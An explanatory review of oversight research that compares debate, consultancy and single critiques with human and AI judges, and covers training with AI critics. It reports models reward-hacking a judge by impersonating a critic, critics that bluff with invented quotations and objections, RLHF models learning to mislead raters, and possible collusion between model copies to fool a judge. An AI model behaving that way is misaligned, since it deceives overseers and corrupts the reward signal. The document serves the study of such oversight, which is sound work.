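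The successes in the 72 cases may not last as models improve. In 20 of them, the model had switched to supporting the right answer during the chat, so the person could get the question right by agreeing with it. In 40 others, people caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer by asking about it in several ways, or did both. A more capable model would give people fewer contradictions to find if it was mistaken but consistent, or if it was deliberately lying.

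### More research, more confidence in wrong answers

The main study in *Confirmation bias* gave people much better conditions for checking. It recruited 106 freelancers who had done well on a short version of the task, and they answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question they gave an initial probability, read an answer by GPT-4 with its reasoning, and gave a second probability. They then searched the web for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that they could research to check its answer.

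The list didn't help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people who didn't, which was not a significant difference. In one of the study's examples, the task is to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differ in a single word. GPT-4 translates one of the words as "cry" and the other as "scream", and its list sensibly includes looking up both. But the list also includes checking the translation of "At the funeral, I" and the grammar of "can only", which are the same in both options. A person could spend several minutes on those checks without getting any closer to knowing which option is right.

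After their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers than they had been just after reading them, even when the answers were wrong. *Confirmation bias* attributes this to people's tendency to look for and favor information that supports what they already believe. A wrong answer often contains many true statements, and people may have become surer of the conclusion each time they confirmed one. The problem persisted in a second wave of participants, who earned a $15 bonus for each right answer.

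The participants' research had some value, since they moved less toward GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. The study can't show exactly why their confidence rose. Some people may have ignored evidence against the answer. Others may never have found any, because the topics were specialized and the experts who reviewed GPT-4's suggestions thought only about 40% of them were likely to help.

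Deference is easier to see in the scores. Anyone who accepted all of GPT-4's answers would have scored exactly 75%. The people who had only its answers averaged 74%, with a standard deviation of four points. Ten other people, who researched the same questions without AI help, averaged 73%, but with a standard deviation of 12 points. Two of them scored 88% and 90%, higher than anyone in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, and the researchers didn't assign them at random. Still, we would expect this pattern if GPT-4's answers raised the scores of some people who would have done badly and lowered the scores of some who would have done well.

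A critique might counteract this bias because it starts from the possibility that the answer is wrong. But the judge may form a belief about the answer before reading the critique, or favor whichever side the more capable AI seems to support. According to *Confirmation bias*, as of 2025 there was no known published test in which an oversight protocol beat open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model as the consultant.

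### Three rounds of debate in 2026

A larger study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026), measured people's opinions before and after a debate. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over statements about science and technology, and each spoke three times, in at most 100 words per turn. The study included 507 people across five experiments, but its main result comes from 92 people who each read one debate.

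In one debate, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false statement was that the country had funded exploratory research into such flights and then given up because they weren't viable. The first debater pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The second, who hadn't seen that point because both wrote at the same time, argued that you can't ban something that doesn't functionally exist. Participants couldn't look anything up, so they had to decide which debater to believe.

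Before reading the debates, 41.3% of the participants chose the true statement, and afterwards 57.6% did (p = 0.028, after correction for multiple tests). Nineteen people switched from the false statement to the true one, and four switched the other way. Those who began with a mistaken belief about the general topic improved most, from 20% to 44%, but neither that change nor the smaller one among the others was statistically significant by itself.

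The improvement is encouraging, but the final accuracy was low. After the debates, 53 of 92 answers (58%) were right, with a standard error of about five points, so accuracy wasn't clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Participants started below 50%, probably because the false statements were designed to sound plausible, and this low starting point partly explains the large improvement.

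Carro and colleagues also tested consultancy on 80 people, who could question a single AI that argued for an assigned statement, either the true one or the false one. The judges' accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, with 16 people switching to the true statement and 18 to the false one. This is roughly what we would expect from an AI that can argue well for either side. As in the earlier studies, the AI didn't choose which statement to defend, so we don't know whether debate would have beaten open consultancy.

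The comparison between the two groups is also weaker than it first appears. Their final accuracies differed by about nine points, with a standard error of nearly eight. Their *changes* in accuracy differed by about 19 points, roughly twice the standard error, but the debate group started ten points lower and so had more room to improve. Debate probably helped people more than this kind of consultancy, but a significant change in one group and no significant change in the other isn't enough to establish that.

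Consultancy made people much more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100, while in the debate group it rose from 58 to 68. After a debate, though, confidence was a useful guide to accuracy. When Carro and colleagues combined the debate group with others who had read debates, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74% of those given with a confidence of at least 75. A developer could use the confident verdicts and send the rest for further checking, but would have to set many verdicts aside.

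Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit carries over to related questions. They had 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer another on the same general topic. Accuracy rose from 50.6% on the first question to 58.4% on the second, but the second figure was not significantly above chance (p = 1.0 after correction). The claim rests mainly on this group's final accuracy being almost the same as the main debate group's. The confidence interval for the difference between the two groups runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the data are consistent with both complete transfer and no transfer.

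We also can't tell from the study whether three rounds were better than one, since every debate had three. The fact about Concorde appeared in the first round, and a judge who believed it might not have needed the other two. In another of the experiments, people discussed a debate in small groups after giving their verdicts. This didn't improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Majority votes among three people who had read the same debate looked more promising. Their accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, although the researchers formed these groups afterwards from people who had mostly never met.

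The results for AI judges varied more than the paper's title suggests. Most models showed no significant change, but GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The models also started with far more factual knowledge than the human judges, which left the better models little room to improve. A debate about Concorde may contain facts that are new to a person but not to a model, and it may still give the model a persuasive case for the wrong answer.

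## Experiments with AI judges: the first critique compared with the full debate

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a weaker AI model instead. For their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues made about five million calls to language models, far more judging than anyone could pay people to do. Researchers pick questions with known answers, have a stronger model argue about them, and count how often the weaker model reaches the right verdict. They hope the gap between the two models resembles the gap between a person and a more capable AI system.

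AI judges resemble human judges only loosely. A weaker model has probably learned from much of the same text as the stronger one, so it may miss the same errors. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that models are worse at judging debates than they could be, because developers mostly train and test them on answering questions directly. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate made people more accurate but did little for most AI judges. An experiment with AI judges can therefore show that a critique contains something a less capable reader can use, but not how often a busy person would use it.

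Kenton and colleagues tested nine kinds of question, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and models of equal or lesser ability as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to defend a randomly assigned answer. Debate also beat an unaided judge when the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see, though it helped no more than giving the judge the article would have. When the judge and debaters had the same information, debate had a small advantage over the unaided judge or none. Changing the number of turns made little difference.

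They also let the consultant choose its own answer, and judges believed the consultant equally often whether that answer was right or wrong. When a debater chose its own answer and faced an opponent, judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones. This suggested that opposition was useful, but it didn't show whether one objection would have been enough.

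### Five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues tested this in May 2026. They used 976 competitive programming problems, where a program is correct if it passes hidden tests, and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a rule that turns one colored grid into another, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right.

One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, wrote an answer. A second copy, the critic, then decided whether to agree with it. In a full debate, each gave two speeches, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The judge could see the task and the answer throughout, so the critic had no hidden evidence to reveal. The main baseline was open consultancy, in which only the proposer gave speeches.

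Two shorter versions had no speeches. In one, the judge saw only the answer, and in the other, it also saw the critic's initial stance, which is a one-turn critique. The table gives the differences in macro-F1 (in points out of 100) with 95% confidence intervals.

| Debater and judge | Tasks | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Full debate minus consultancy | One critique minus answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
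| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | +18.5 (14.6 to 22.5) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | +17.7 (7.4 to 27.9) |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | +14.0 (3.6 to 24.0) |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | −1.6 (−3.9 to 0.8) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | +2.3 (−1.0 to 5.7) |

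Debate clearly helped the first three judges. With simpler instructions for the judge, the first gain shrank to 7.3 points, so Elasky and colleagues report a range of gains from 7 to 16 points. They found no effect on the last two pairs, though they could have missed a gain smaller than about three to five points.

The extra text alone doesn't explain the gains. Elasky and colleagues also tested both Qwen pairs with a second consultant, which wrote and defended a separate answer. This made no clear difference to the larger pair's judge and made the smaller pair's judge worse.

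The next table separates the two kinds of error. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of all answers that were wrong but accepted, and the second is the percentage that were right but rejected.

| Judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.0 / 4.7 | 16.0 / 3.5 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 8.7 / 3.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3 / 10.8 | 18.3 / 0.8 | 9.2 / 0.0 | 8.3 / 0.0 |
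| Opus 4.5 | 16.0 / 21.0 | 27.7 / 2.5 | 19.2 / 0.8 | 18.5 / 0.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 13.0 / 3.7 | 13.5 / 4.6 | 14.9 / 3.2 | 13.5 / 3.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 11.3 / 13.8 | 13.3 / 10.3 | 11.1 / 11.4 | 14.9 / 7.5 |

Elasky and colleagues emphasize that debate helps mostly by stopping judges from accepting wrong answers. That is true when debate is compared with consultancy, which made the two puzzle judges far too trusting, but not always when it is compared with showing the judge the answer alone. Opus 4.5 accepted slightly more wrong answers after a critique than it did unaided (19.2% against 16.0%), and its score improved because it rejected fewer right ones. In that case, the critic would not have helped a developer who worries mainly about rewarding bad answers.

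### What the rebuttals added

On the three pairs where debate helped, removing all the speeches and leaving only the critic's initial stance hardly changed the judge's verdicts. They stayed the same on 96.3% of the programs in the larger Qwen pair, 99.2% of the puzzles in the Gemini pair and 94.1% in the Opus pair. For the Qwen judge, the speeches changed 36 of 976 verdicts and produced a net eight more errors. A rough 95% interval for their effect runs from half a percentage point fewer errors to two points more, so any benefit was very small. The one-turn version also cost between a quarter and a half as much as the full debate on these three pairs.

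These agreement rates may slightly understate the influence of the speeches, because the critic usually agreed with the proposer. In the larger Qwen pair, the critic objected to only 23% of the programs. If all 36 changed verdicts were on those programs, the judge would have changed its verdict on about 16% of them.

A rebuttal also had very little to correct. In theory, a judge needs one when it would otherwise believe a false objection. But after a single critique, Gemini 3 Flash rejected no right answers and Opus 4.5 rejected only 0.8%. The critics in those two pairs objected to fewer than 3% of the right answers they saw. Even a perfect rebuttal could hardly have improved those verdicts, so the result is weak evidence about critics that often raise false alarms.

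The smaller Qwen pair is the more informative test of rebuttals because its critic objected to about 16% of the right answers. Adding the speeches changed 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 from acceptance to rejection. The judge rejected fewer right answers (7.5% instead of 11.4%) but accepted more wrong ones (14.9% instead of 11.1%). The speeches made this judge accept the proposer's answers more often, but did not make it better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

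Other evidence on the number of turns is mixed. Elasky and colleagues' result matches what Kenton and colleagues found in 2024. But in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where the models were learning from the judge's verdicts, adding a rebuttal helped a weakened judge considerably. Elasky and colleagues didn't train any models, and they don't claim that rebuttals would be useless in training.

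### Why the critic helped some judges and not others

All five debaters were better at checking answers than at producing them. They solved 60% to 74% of the tasks but judged 76% to 91% of answers correctly. This can't explain why some pairs gained and others didn't, because it was just as true of the two pairs that gained nothing.

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions instead. The critic has to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer, and the judge has to check the critic's claims rather than just repeat them.

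The gpt-oss pair clearly failed the condition on the critic. gpt-oss-120B solves more problems than gpt-oss-20B, but as a critic it approved wrong programs more often than the smaller model did when judging alone (17.3% of all answers, compared with 13.0%). Calculated from the paper's counts, the critic's macro-F1 was about 0.73, compared with 0.79 for the unaided judge. In the smaller Qwen pair, the critic and the unaided judge scored almost the same, while in the larger pair the critic scored about 0.86 and the unaided judge 0.66.

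To measure checking, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' explanations and record whether each judge had done its own work, such as tracing the program on an input. These are the rates among correct verdicts:

| Judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
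| Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The two judges that gained nothing checked much less when a critic was present. They seem to have relied on the critic's opinion instead of checking for themselves. Each code rate is based on 51 to 89 explanations, so the margins of error are around 10 to 13 points, much too small to account for the drop in gpt-oss-20B's checking. But no person had verified the scoring, and some of the explanations Claude Opus graded were by another Claude model.

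Both conditions held in three pairs and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either alone would be enough. It also can't separate their effect from that of general ability, because there were only five pairs and the three judges that benefited belonged to the most capable ones.

It isn't clear how much the judges' checking contributed, even where debate worked. On those three pairs, a judge that saw the critic's stance scored within three points of the critic's own macro-F1, so a developer could have got labels about as good by using the critic's verdict without a judge. Checking becomes valuable when the critic is unreliable or dishonest, and these critics had no incentive to deceive. Their instructions described the exchange as a collaboration in which the proposer and critic could both win.

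### Three transcripts

Elasky and colleagues illustrate their explanation with three debates, which they print in full. The transcripts differ from the paper's account of them in some important ways.

In one debate from the larger Qwen pair, the program receives two numbers, n and s. It has to build a tree with n nodes in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to s, or print "No" if there isn't one. A node's subtree consists of the node and everything below it. The smallest possible total comes from a star, where all the other nodes are attached directly to the root. The root's subtree then has size n and the other n − 1 subtrees have size 1, for a total of 2n − 1.

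The program rejects s only if s is below n or above the maximum. When n = 3 and s = 3, the smallest possible total is 5, so the program should print "No". Instead, it prints "Yes" and a tree whose total is 5.

According to the paper, the judge accepted this program when it saw the answer alone, but in the debate the critic pointed out the 2n − 1 bound, and the judge then confirmed it and built the failing case itself. In the transcript, the critic reported finding no bugs. It had even tried n = 2 and s = 2, on which the program fails, but wrongly recorded "Yes" as the correct output.

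The bound does appear in the critic's first speech, in reasoning that the critic should have kept private. The critic worked out that the minimum is 2n − 1 and that the program might be wrong. It then recalled an instruction not to change its position and argued that the program was correct. The judge chose the case n = 3, s = 3 on its own, traced the program on it, rejected the program, and noted that the critic had missed the bug.

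The proposer's reply answers "boundary condition concerns", so the judge could probably see the leaked reasoning too. If the judge got the bound from it, the useful information came out by accident, in a speech that the one-turn version would have left out. Otherwise, the judge found the bug on its own. Either way, the judge wasn't confirming an objection the critic had made. The example also shows a drawback of fixing the critic's position in advance, since a critic that discovers a flaw late has to argue against its own discovery.

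The Opus transcript is similar. The critic wondered whether it was suspicious that a wrong grid contained two copies of the input, decided that it wasn't, and agreed with the grid. The judge returned to that doubt, concluded from the examples that each should contain only one copy, and rejected the answer. Here the doubt was in the critic's initial stance, so a one-turn critique would have included it. A critic that reports the doubts it has dismissed may therefore be more useful than one that gives only its conclusion.

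The gpt-oss transcript is the paper's example of a judge that ignored a good objection. The task is to find the fewest points to block on a grid of integer points so that nobody can step from inside a circle of radius n to outside it. The program starts with m = 1, doubles m until it is at least n, and then prints 4m.

The program in the transcript has a special case for n = 0, which prints the right answer, 1. The critic misread the program, claiming that it printed 4n, and the judge was right to dismiss that objection. The paper reports instead that the program fails when n = 0, that the critic pointed this out, and that the judge invented the special case.

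The program's real flaw is the doubling. For n = 4, the program prints 16, but drawing the grid shows that the minimum is 20 points. The critic never mentioned this, and in its second speech it gave the doubling formula as the correct answer. The judge tested n = 10 and listed 64 as both the program's output and the expected output, but the right answer is 56. The judge had taken the formula from the proposer's argument and used it to check the proposer's program.

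So the critic reached the right verdict but gave a false reason, which the judge correctly rejected before reaching the wrong verdict. The critic's initial stance in this debate was just the word "DISAGREE", so a judge shown only that would have nothing to check. If the other gpt-oss critics were equally brief, the lack of improvement on that pair is little evidence about critiques that give reasons.

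These three debates, out of more than 3,000, don't affect the macro-F1 results, which come from comparing verdicts with hidden tests and answer grids. But they do weaken the explanation, because the critic didn't present the actual flaw to the judge as an objection in any of them. The paper's examples also draw on notes from the same AI reviewer that scored the judges' checking, so a person should confirm a sample of those scores before anyone relies on them.

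### How the judge's instructions changed the result

Elasky and colleagues originally instructed the code judge to trace an example, distrust the proposer's defense, and require a specific failing input before rejecting a program. They reran the larger Qwen pair first with simpler instructions and then with the critic's own model as the judge. The table gives macro-F1.

| Judge | Instructions | Answer alone | One critique | Full debate |
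|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.746 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.801 | 0.847 | 0.837 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.788 | 0.846 | 0.839 |

The judge's score with one critique stayed almost constant, just below the critic's own score of about 0.86, but its unaided score changed. Simpler instructions cut the benefit of the critique from 18.5 points to 10.1, so almost half of the original benefit came from instructions that made the unaided judge worse. The stronger judge cut the benefit to about five points. The judge and critic were then the same model, so the remaining benefit suggests that a model can gain a little from a critique by another copy of itself.

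The skeptical instructions may have encouraged the judge to invent bugs. In one excerpt in the paper, the proposer and the critic both say that a correct program is correct, but the judge rejects it. The judge objects to a line that would corrupt a list if a certain variable were −1, even though the line before it rules that case out.

Simpler instructions lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores, though, partly because it more often failed to give its verdict in the required format. The critic still didn't help this judge.

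### Checking a critic before using it

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, recommend an audit before using critiques to label answers. The developer first takes a small set of answers from the intended task, whose correctness is already known, and checks whether the critic's verdicts are more accurate than those of the judge reading the answers alone. If they are, the developer runs some short debates and reads them to see whether the judge tests the critic's claims. If either check fails, adding more rounds is unlikely to help.

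A small set of problems will reveal only a large advantage. The intervals for the benefit of a critique extended roughly ten points in each direction with about 120 puzzles, and about four with 976 programs. The developer would also need to repeat the audit after changing the judge or its instructions, since either can change the benefit a great deal. Someone also has to check the critic's reasons, because scoring only its verdicts would count the false objection in the gpt-oss transcript as a success.

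The audit also depends on a trustworthy answer key. When Elasky and colleagues used BigCodeBench, a popular set of 1,140 programming tasks, they judged that 57% of the tasks had a problem in the specification or the tests. One task asks for a list of dates with both endpoints included, so January 1 to January 10 should give ten dates, but its test passes only programs that return nine. A critic that approved a correct program would be marked wrong. In an earlier experiment with the unrevised tasks, after a debate, judges accepted 90% of the answers marked wrong, compared with 30% when they saw the answer alone. The researchers traced this mostly to faulty specifications and tests.

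The researchers' pilot debates in mathematics used problems with a known final answer, but models often reached that answer through bad reasoning. A critic that found a real mistake in the proof would then be marked wrong for rejecting a correct answer. The researchers plan to switch to problems with a marking scheme for each step. They haven't yet tested whether one critique is enough for research proposals, long pieces of writing or other work without an answer key.

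## What happens when critiques are used to train models

When researchers test critiques on AI judges without training any model, the critic faces the same kinds of mistakes throughout. In training, the model that writes the answers changes in response to the judge's verdicts, so flaws that get past the critic and the judge more often than others become more common.

Suppose a critic catches 90% of obvious flaws but only 10% of subtle ones, and 95% of the author's wrong answers have an obvious flaw while the other 5% have only a subtle one. The critic then catches 86% of the wrong answers. The developer keeps the answers that pass and trains the author to reproduce that mix. Subtle flaws pass nine times as often as obvious ones, so they rise from 5% of the wrong answers to 32%, and the critic now catches only 64%. After a second round, subtle flaws make up 81% of the wrong answers and the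 critic catches 25%, although its catch rate for each type of flaw hasn't changed. The author may also make fewer mistakes overall, but the remaining ones are harder to find.

The developer can keep training the critic to spot subtle flaws. But if the critic is rewarded for persuading the judge, it may learn that invented objections work as well as real ones.

### One training step

Google DeepMind trained an author and a critic together in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is RLHF with an AI judge in place of human raters. One step of the main protocol works like this:

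1. The author writes a solution to a mathematics problem. It reasons privately first, and neither the critic nor the judge sees that reasoning.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons privately, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the author's final answer is right. It does this eight times.
4. The author's reward is the share of the eight votes that accept its answer, and the critic's reward is the rest. If six votes accept it, the author gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.
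5. The training algorithm compares several solutions to the same problem, or several critiques of the same solution, and makes the ones with higher rewards more likely.

The author and the critic are the same model with different instructions, so training changes both. The judge never changes and earns nothing.

Neither the author nor the critic is rewarded directly for being right. If a solution is correct, a critic that confirms it gets a reward close to zero, while one that changes two of the judge's eight votes with a made-up objection gets 0.25. An author that hides an error from the judge gets the same reward as one that solves the problem. The method therefore depends on true claims persuading the judge more often than false ones.

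### Earlier attempts

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that training can teach a model to mislead its raters. The researchers trained models with RLHF, without critiques, on questions about stories (QuALITY) and programming problems (APPS). People then had limited time, for example three to ten minutes, to judge whether answers were correct.

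*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* found that RLHF made the models better at convincing people but not at the tasks themselves. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS. To make the comparison fair, the paper calculated this rate only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

These figures may be weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. There is still an incentive to mislead whenever a rater can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, but the size of the effect is unknown.

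In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues worked on the opposite problem of how to train a model to write solutions that are easy to check. In their prover-verifier games, a model (the prover) learns to write solutions that a much smaller model (the verifier) can evaluate. Elasky and colleagues point out that this rewards clear reasoning, not true conclusions. Clear reasoning still helps a critic, because a false step is easier to point to when the solution states each step.

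Researchers had also trained models to debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first significant improvement in judges' accuracy from such training, which an earlier attempt had failed to show. But the researchers assigned the answers that the debaters argued for, and half of those answers were wrong. The experiment could therefore test whether judges reached better verdicts, but not whether the model writing the answers learned to give better ones.

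### Mathematics with and without a critic

In the Google DeepMind study, the author model chose its own answers. The study used private problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary school students, and held back half of them for testing. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model served as both author and critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The author's accuracy started slightly below the judge's and soon passed it.

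The researchers used the answer key only to measure progress, except in one comparison run where a program rewarded the author for matching it. The table shows the author's accuracy on the held-out problems.

| What decides the author's reward | Best accuracy | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge, no critic | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| AI judge, one critique | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
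| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The critique recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key (2.1 of 4.7 points). This gain is small, and it comes from comparing three runs without a critic to four with one. According to the paper, its statistics also overstate the certainty of the result because they treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

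The last column matters more. A developer who has no answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, and so wouldn't know when to stop.

Without a critic, the author's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns more by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better. To track it, the researchers measured how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

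MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers accepted, TN is the number of wrong answers rejected, FP is the number of wrong answers accepted, and FN is the number of right answers rejected. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

For example, suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 65 of the right ones and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. The judge's MCC is 0.63. If the author learns to write more persuasively, the judge might accept 69 of the right solutions and 25 of the wrong ones. The author's average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.94, but the judge's MCC falls to 0.29. In the study, MCC fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

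One of the paper's transcripts shows what the author learned to do without a critic. In the problem, a boss adds nine letters to a pile during the day, in order from 1 to 9, and a secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the different orders in which the secretary might type the remaining letters.

The author wrongly assumed that letter 9 is always the first one typed after lunch. It then counted the ways to choose which of the first seven letters are left, and answered 2⁷ = 128. But letter 9 might arrive later in the afternoon, or the secretary might have typed it before lunch. If letters 2 and 5 are left, there are four possibilities (9-5-2, 5-9-2, 5-2-9 and 5-2), and the author counted only one. With k of the first seven letters left, there are k + 2 possibilities, which gives 704 in total.

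The author padded this solution with remarks attributed to others, including "Bob can't find flaws", although Bob, the critic, took no part in that run. The judge accepted the answer. In summarizing the argument, it put letter 9 last, although the author had put it first, and didn't notice that both orders are possible. A critique that listed 5-9-2 would have given the judge something definite to check.

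Such impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge hadn't changed, but its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, apparently because the author had learned to write in a way that discouraged checking.

Solutions from late in the runs with a critic didn't contain these tricks, though the author still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. In one example, the author had to minimise an expression and reduced the task to finding the smallest possible sum of three positive numbers that meet certain conditions. It took that sum to be about 3.62. In fewer than 100 words, the critic correctly replied that the cubic equation whose solutions should be the three numbers has only one real solution at that value, so the three numbers don't exist. The judge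 confirmed this by working through the algebra and rejected the author's answer of about 15.86. The true minimum is about 15.97, so close that a rough numerical check could easily have missed the error.

### The critic that won by writing more

In preliminary runs with no limit on critique length, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. The author's accuracy collapsed, according to the blog post that accompanied *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

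The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. The instructions stated the limit, and the critic lost reward in proportion to the number of words over it. The critic could still reason privately at any length. Results were similar at all three limits, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated.

The 100-word limit doesn't remove the underlying causes. The judge still prefers long text, and the critic still writes second, so it can fit its objection to the solution while the author has to prepare for any objection. A hundred words is also enough to say that a cubic has one real solution, but may be too few to explain an error that depends on several distant steps. The researchers acknowledge this drawback, and they expect critics to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

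Training with a critic also takes more computing power, because every solution needs a critique and the judge has more to read. To keep training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the author to write solutions. As a result, the author took more steps to reach its best accuracy. Giving the author and critic separate models might stop them from interfering with each other's learning, but would double the memory needed.

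### A dishonest critic can still train a better author

The critic's usual instructions were to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that change the answer. Early in training, it often conceded that a solution was correct. By the end, the reward had overridden these instructions, so the critic rarely conceded and behaved the same way as a critic instructed to always argue against the solution.

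Some of the later critiques pointed out steps that the author had skipped. Others were complaints about the wording of the problem, such as whether "numbers" meant real or complex ones. In one transcript, the critic claimed that a correct solution mishandled a special case, but the author had checked that case separately, and the judge wasn't fooled that time.

With a weaker judge, the critic mostly bluffed. It made up quotations from the solution, claimed the author had misread the question, and wrote in bold and capital letters. The judge often accepted these critiques, but the author still ended up more accurate than when trained without a critic. In another run with the weaker judge, the researchers instructed the author to give wrong answers and the critic to mislead the judge. The author soon stopped following its instructions and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual, while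 the critic kept inventing errors.

One possible explanation is that the author learns from differences between rewards, not from whether each verdict is correct. Suppose that, without a critic, right solutions receive an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.7. A critic that makes confident but baseless objections might lower these to 0.6 and 0.2. The judge would then reject many more right solutions, but the author's advantage from being right would grow from 0.2 to 0.4. This is only a guess, since the researchers say they don't fully understand why debate helped. It fits a concurrent experiment they describe, in which the author's accuracy rose even as the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques.

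The researchers can accept some dishonesty because they discard the critic after training and keep only the author's first answer. But a critic trained this way is a poor choice for helping human reviewers, because it has learned to object to nearly everything, and a reviewer who sees its critiques needs each verdict to be right.

In a separate experiment, the researchers had difficulty rewarding the critic for honesty. They kept the author fixed and used the answer key to train the critic. When they rewarded it for saying whether solutions were right, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy or because the judge seldom changed them.

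The method also assumes that both sides try to win, a limit that better rewards wouldn't remove. If the model were already misaligned, its two copies could cooperate to fool the judge.

### Whether a rebuttal helps in training

The study compared a single critique with a longer exchange in which the author replied to the critique before the judge voted. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, the reply made no difference because a single critique had already kept the judge reliable.

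The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. This time the judge stayed most reliable with a critique and a rebuttal, less so with a critique alone, and least with neither. The author's accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, it nearly matched the author's accuracy under the normal judge with one critique. The rebuttals were often poor, and the author also began using capital letters and accusations, but the rebuttals seem to have returned the judge's attention to the mathematics.

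Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied the same issue in 2026 without training a model. For each question, it had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model scored the results. The researchers then calculated how accurate the author would be if it always submitted the highest-scoring of, say, ten solutions. Selecting this way imitates training, but it can't show whether the author would learn a trick that works on every question. Even without training, the model calls cost about $500 per question.

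On programming problems, picking the solutions that the judge scored highest made the author less accurate when there was no critic. With one critique, it made the author more accurate, and adding a rebuttal helped further. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, picking by the judge's score worked well even without a critic, and a rebuttal again improved accuracy. But on mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, the rebuttal made the author less accurate. These differences between tasks are tentative because the main experiment covered only 28 questions.

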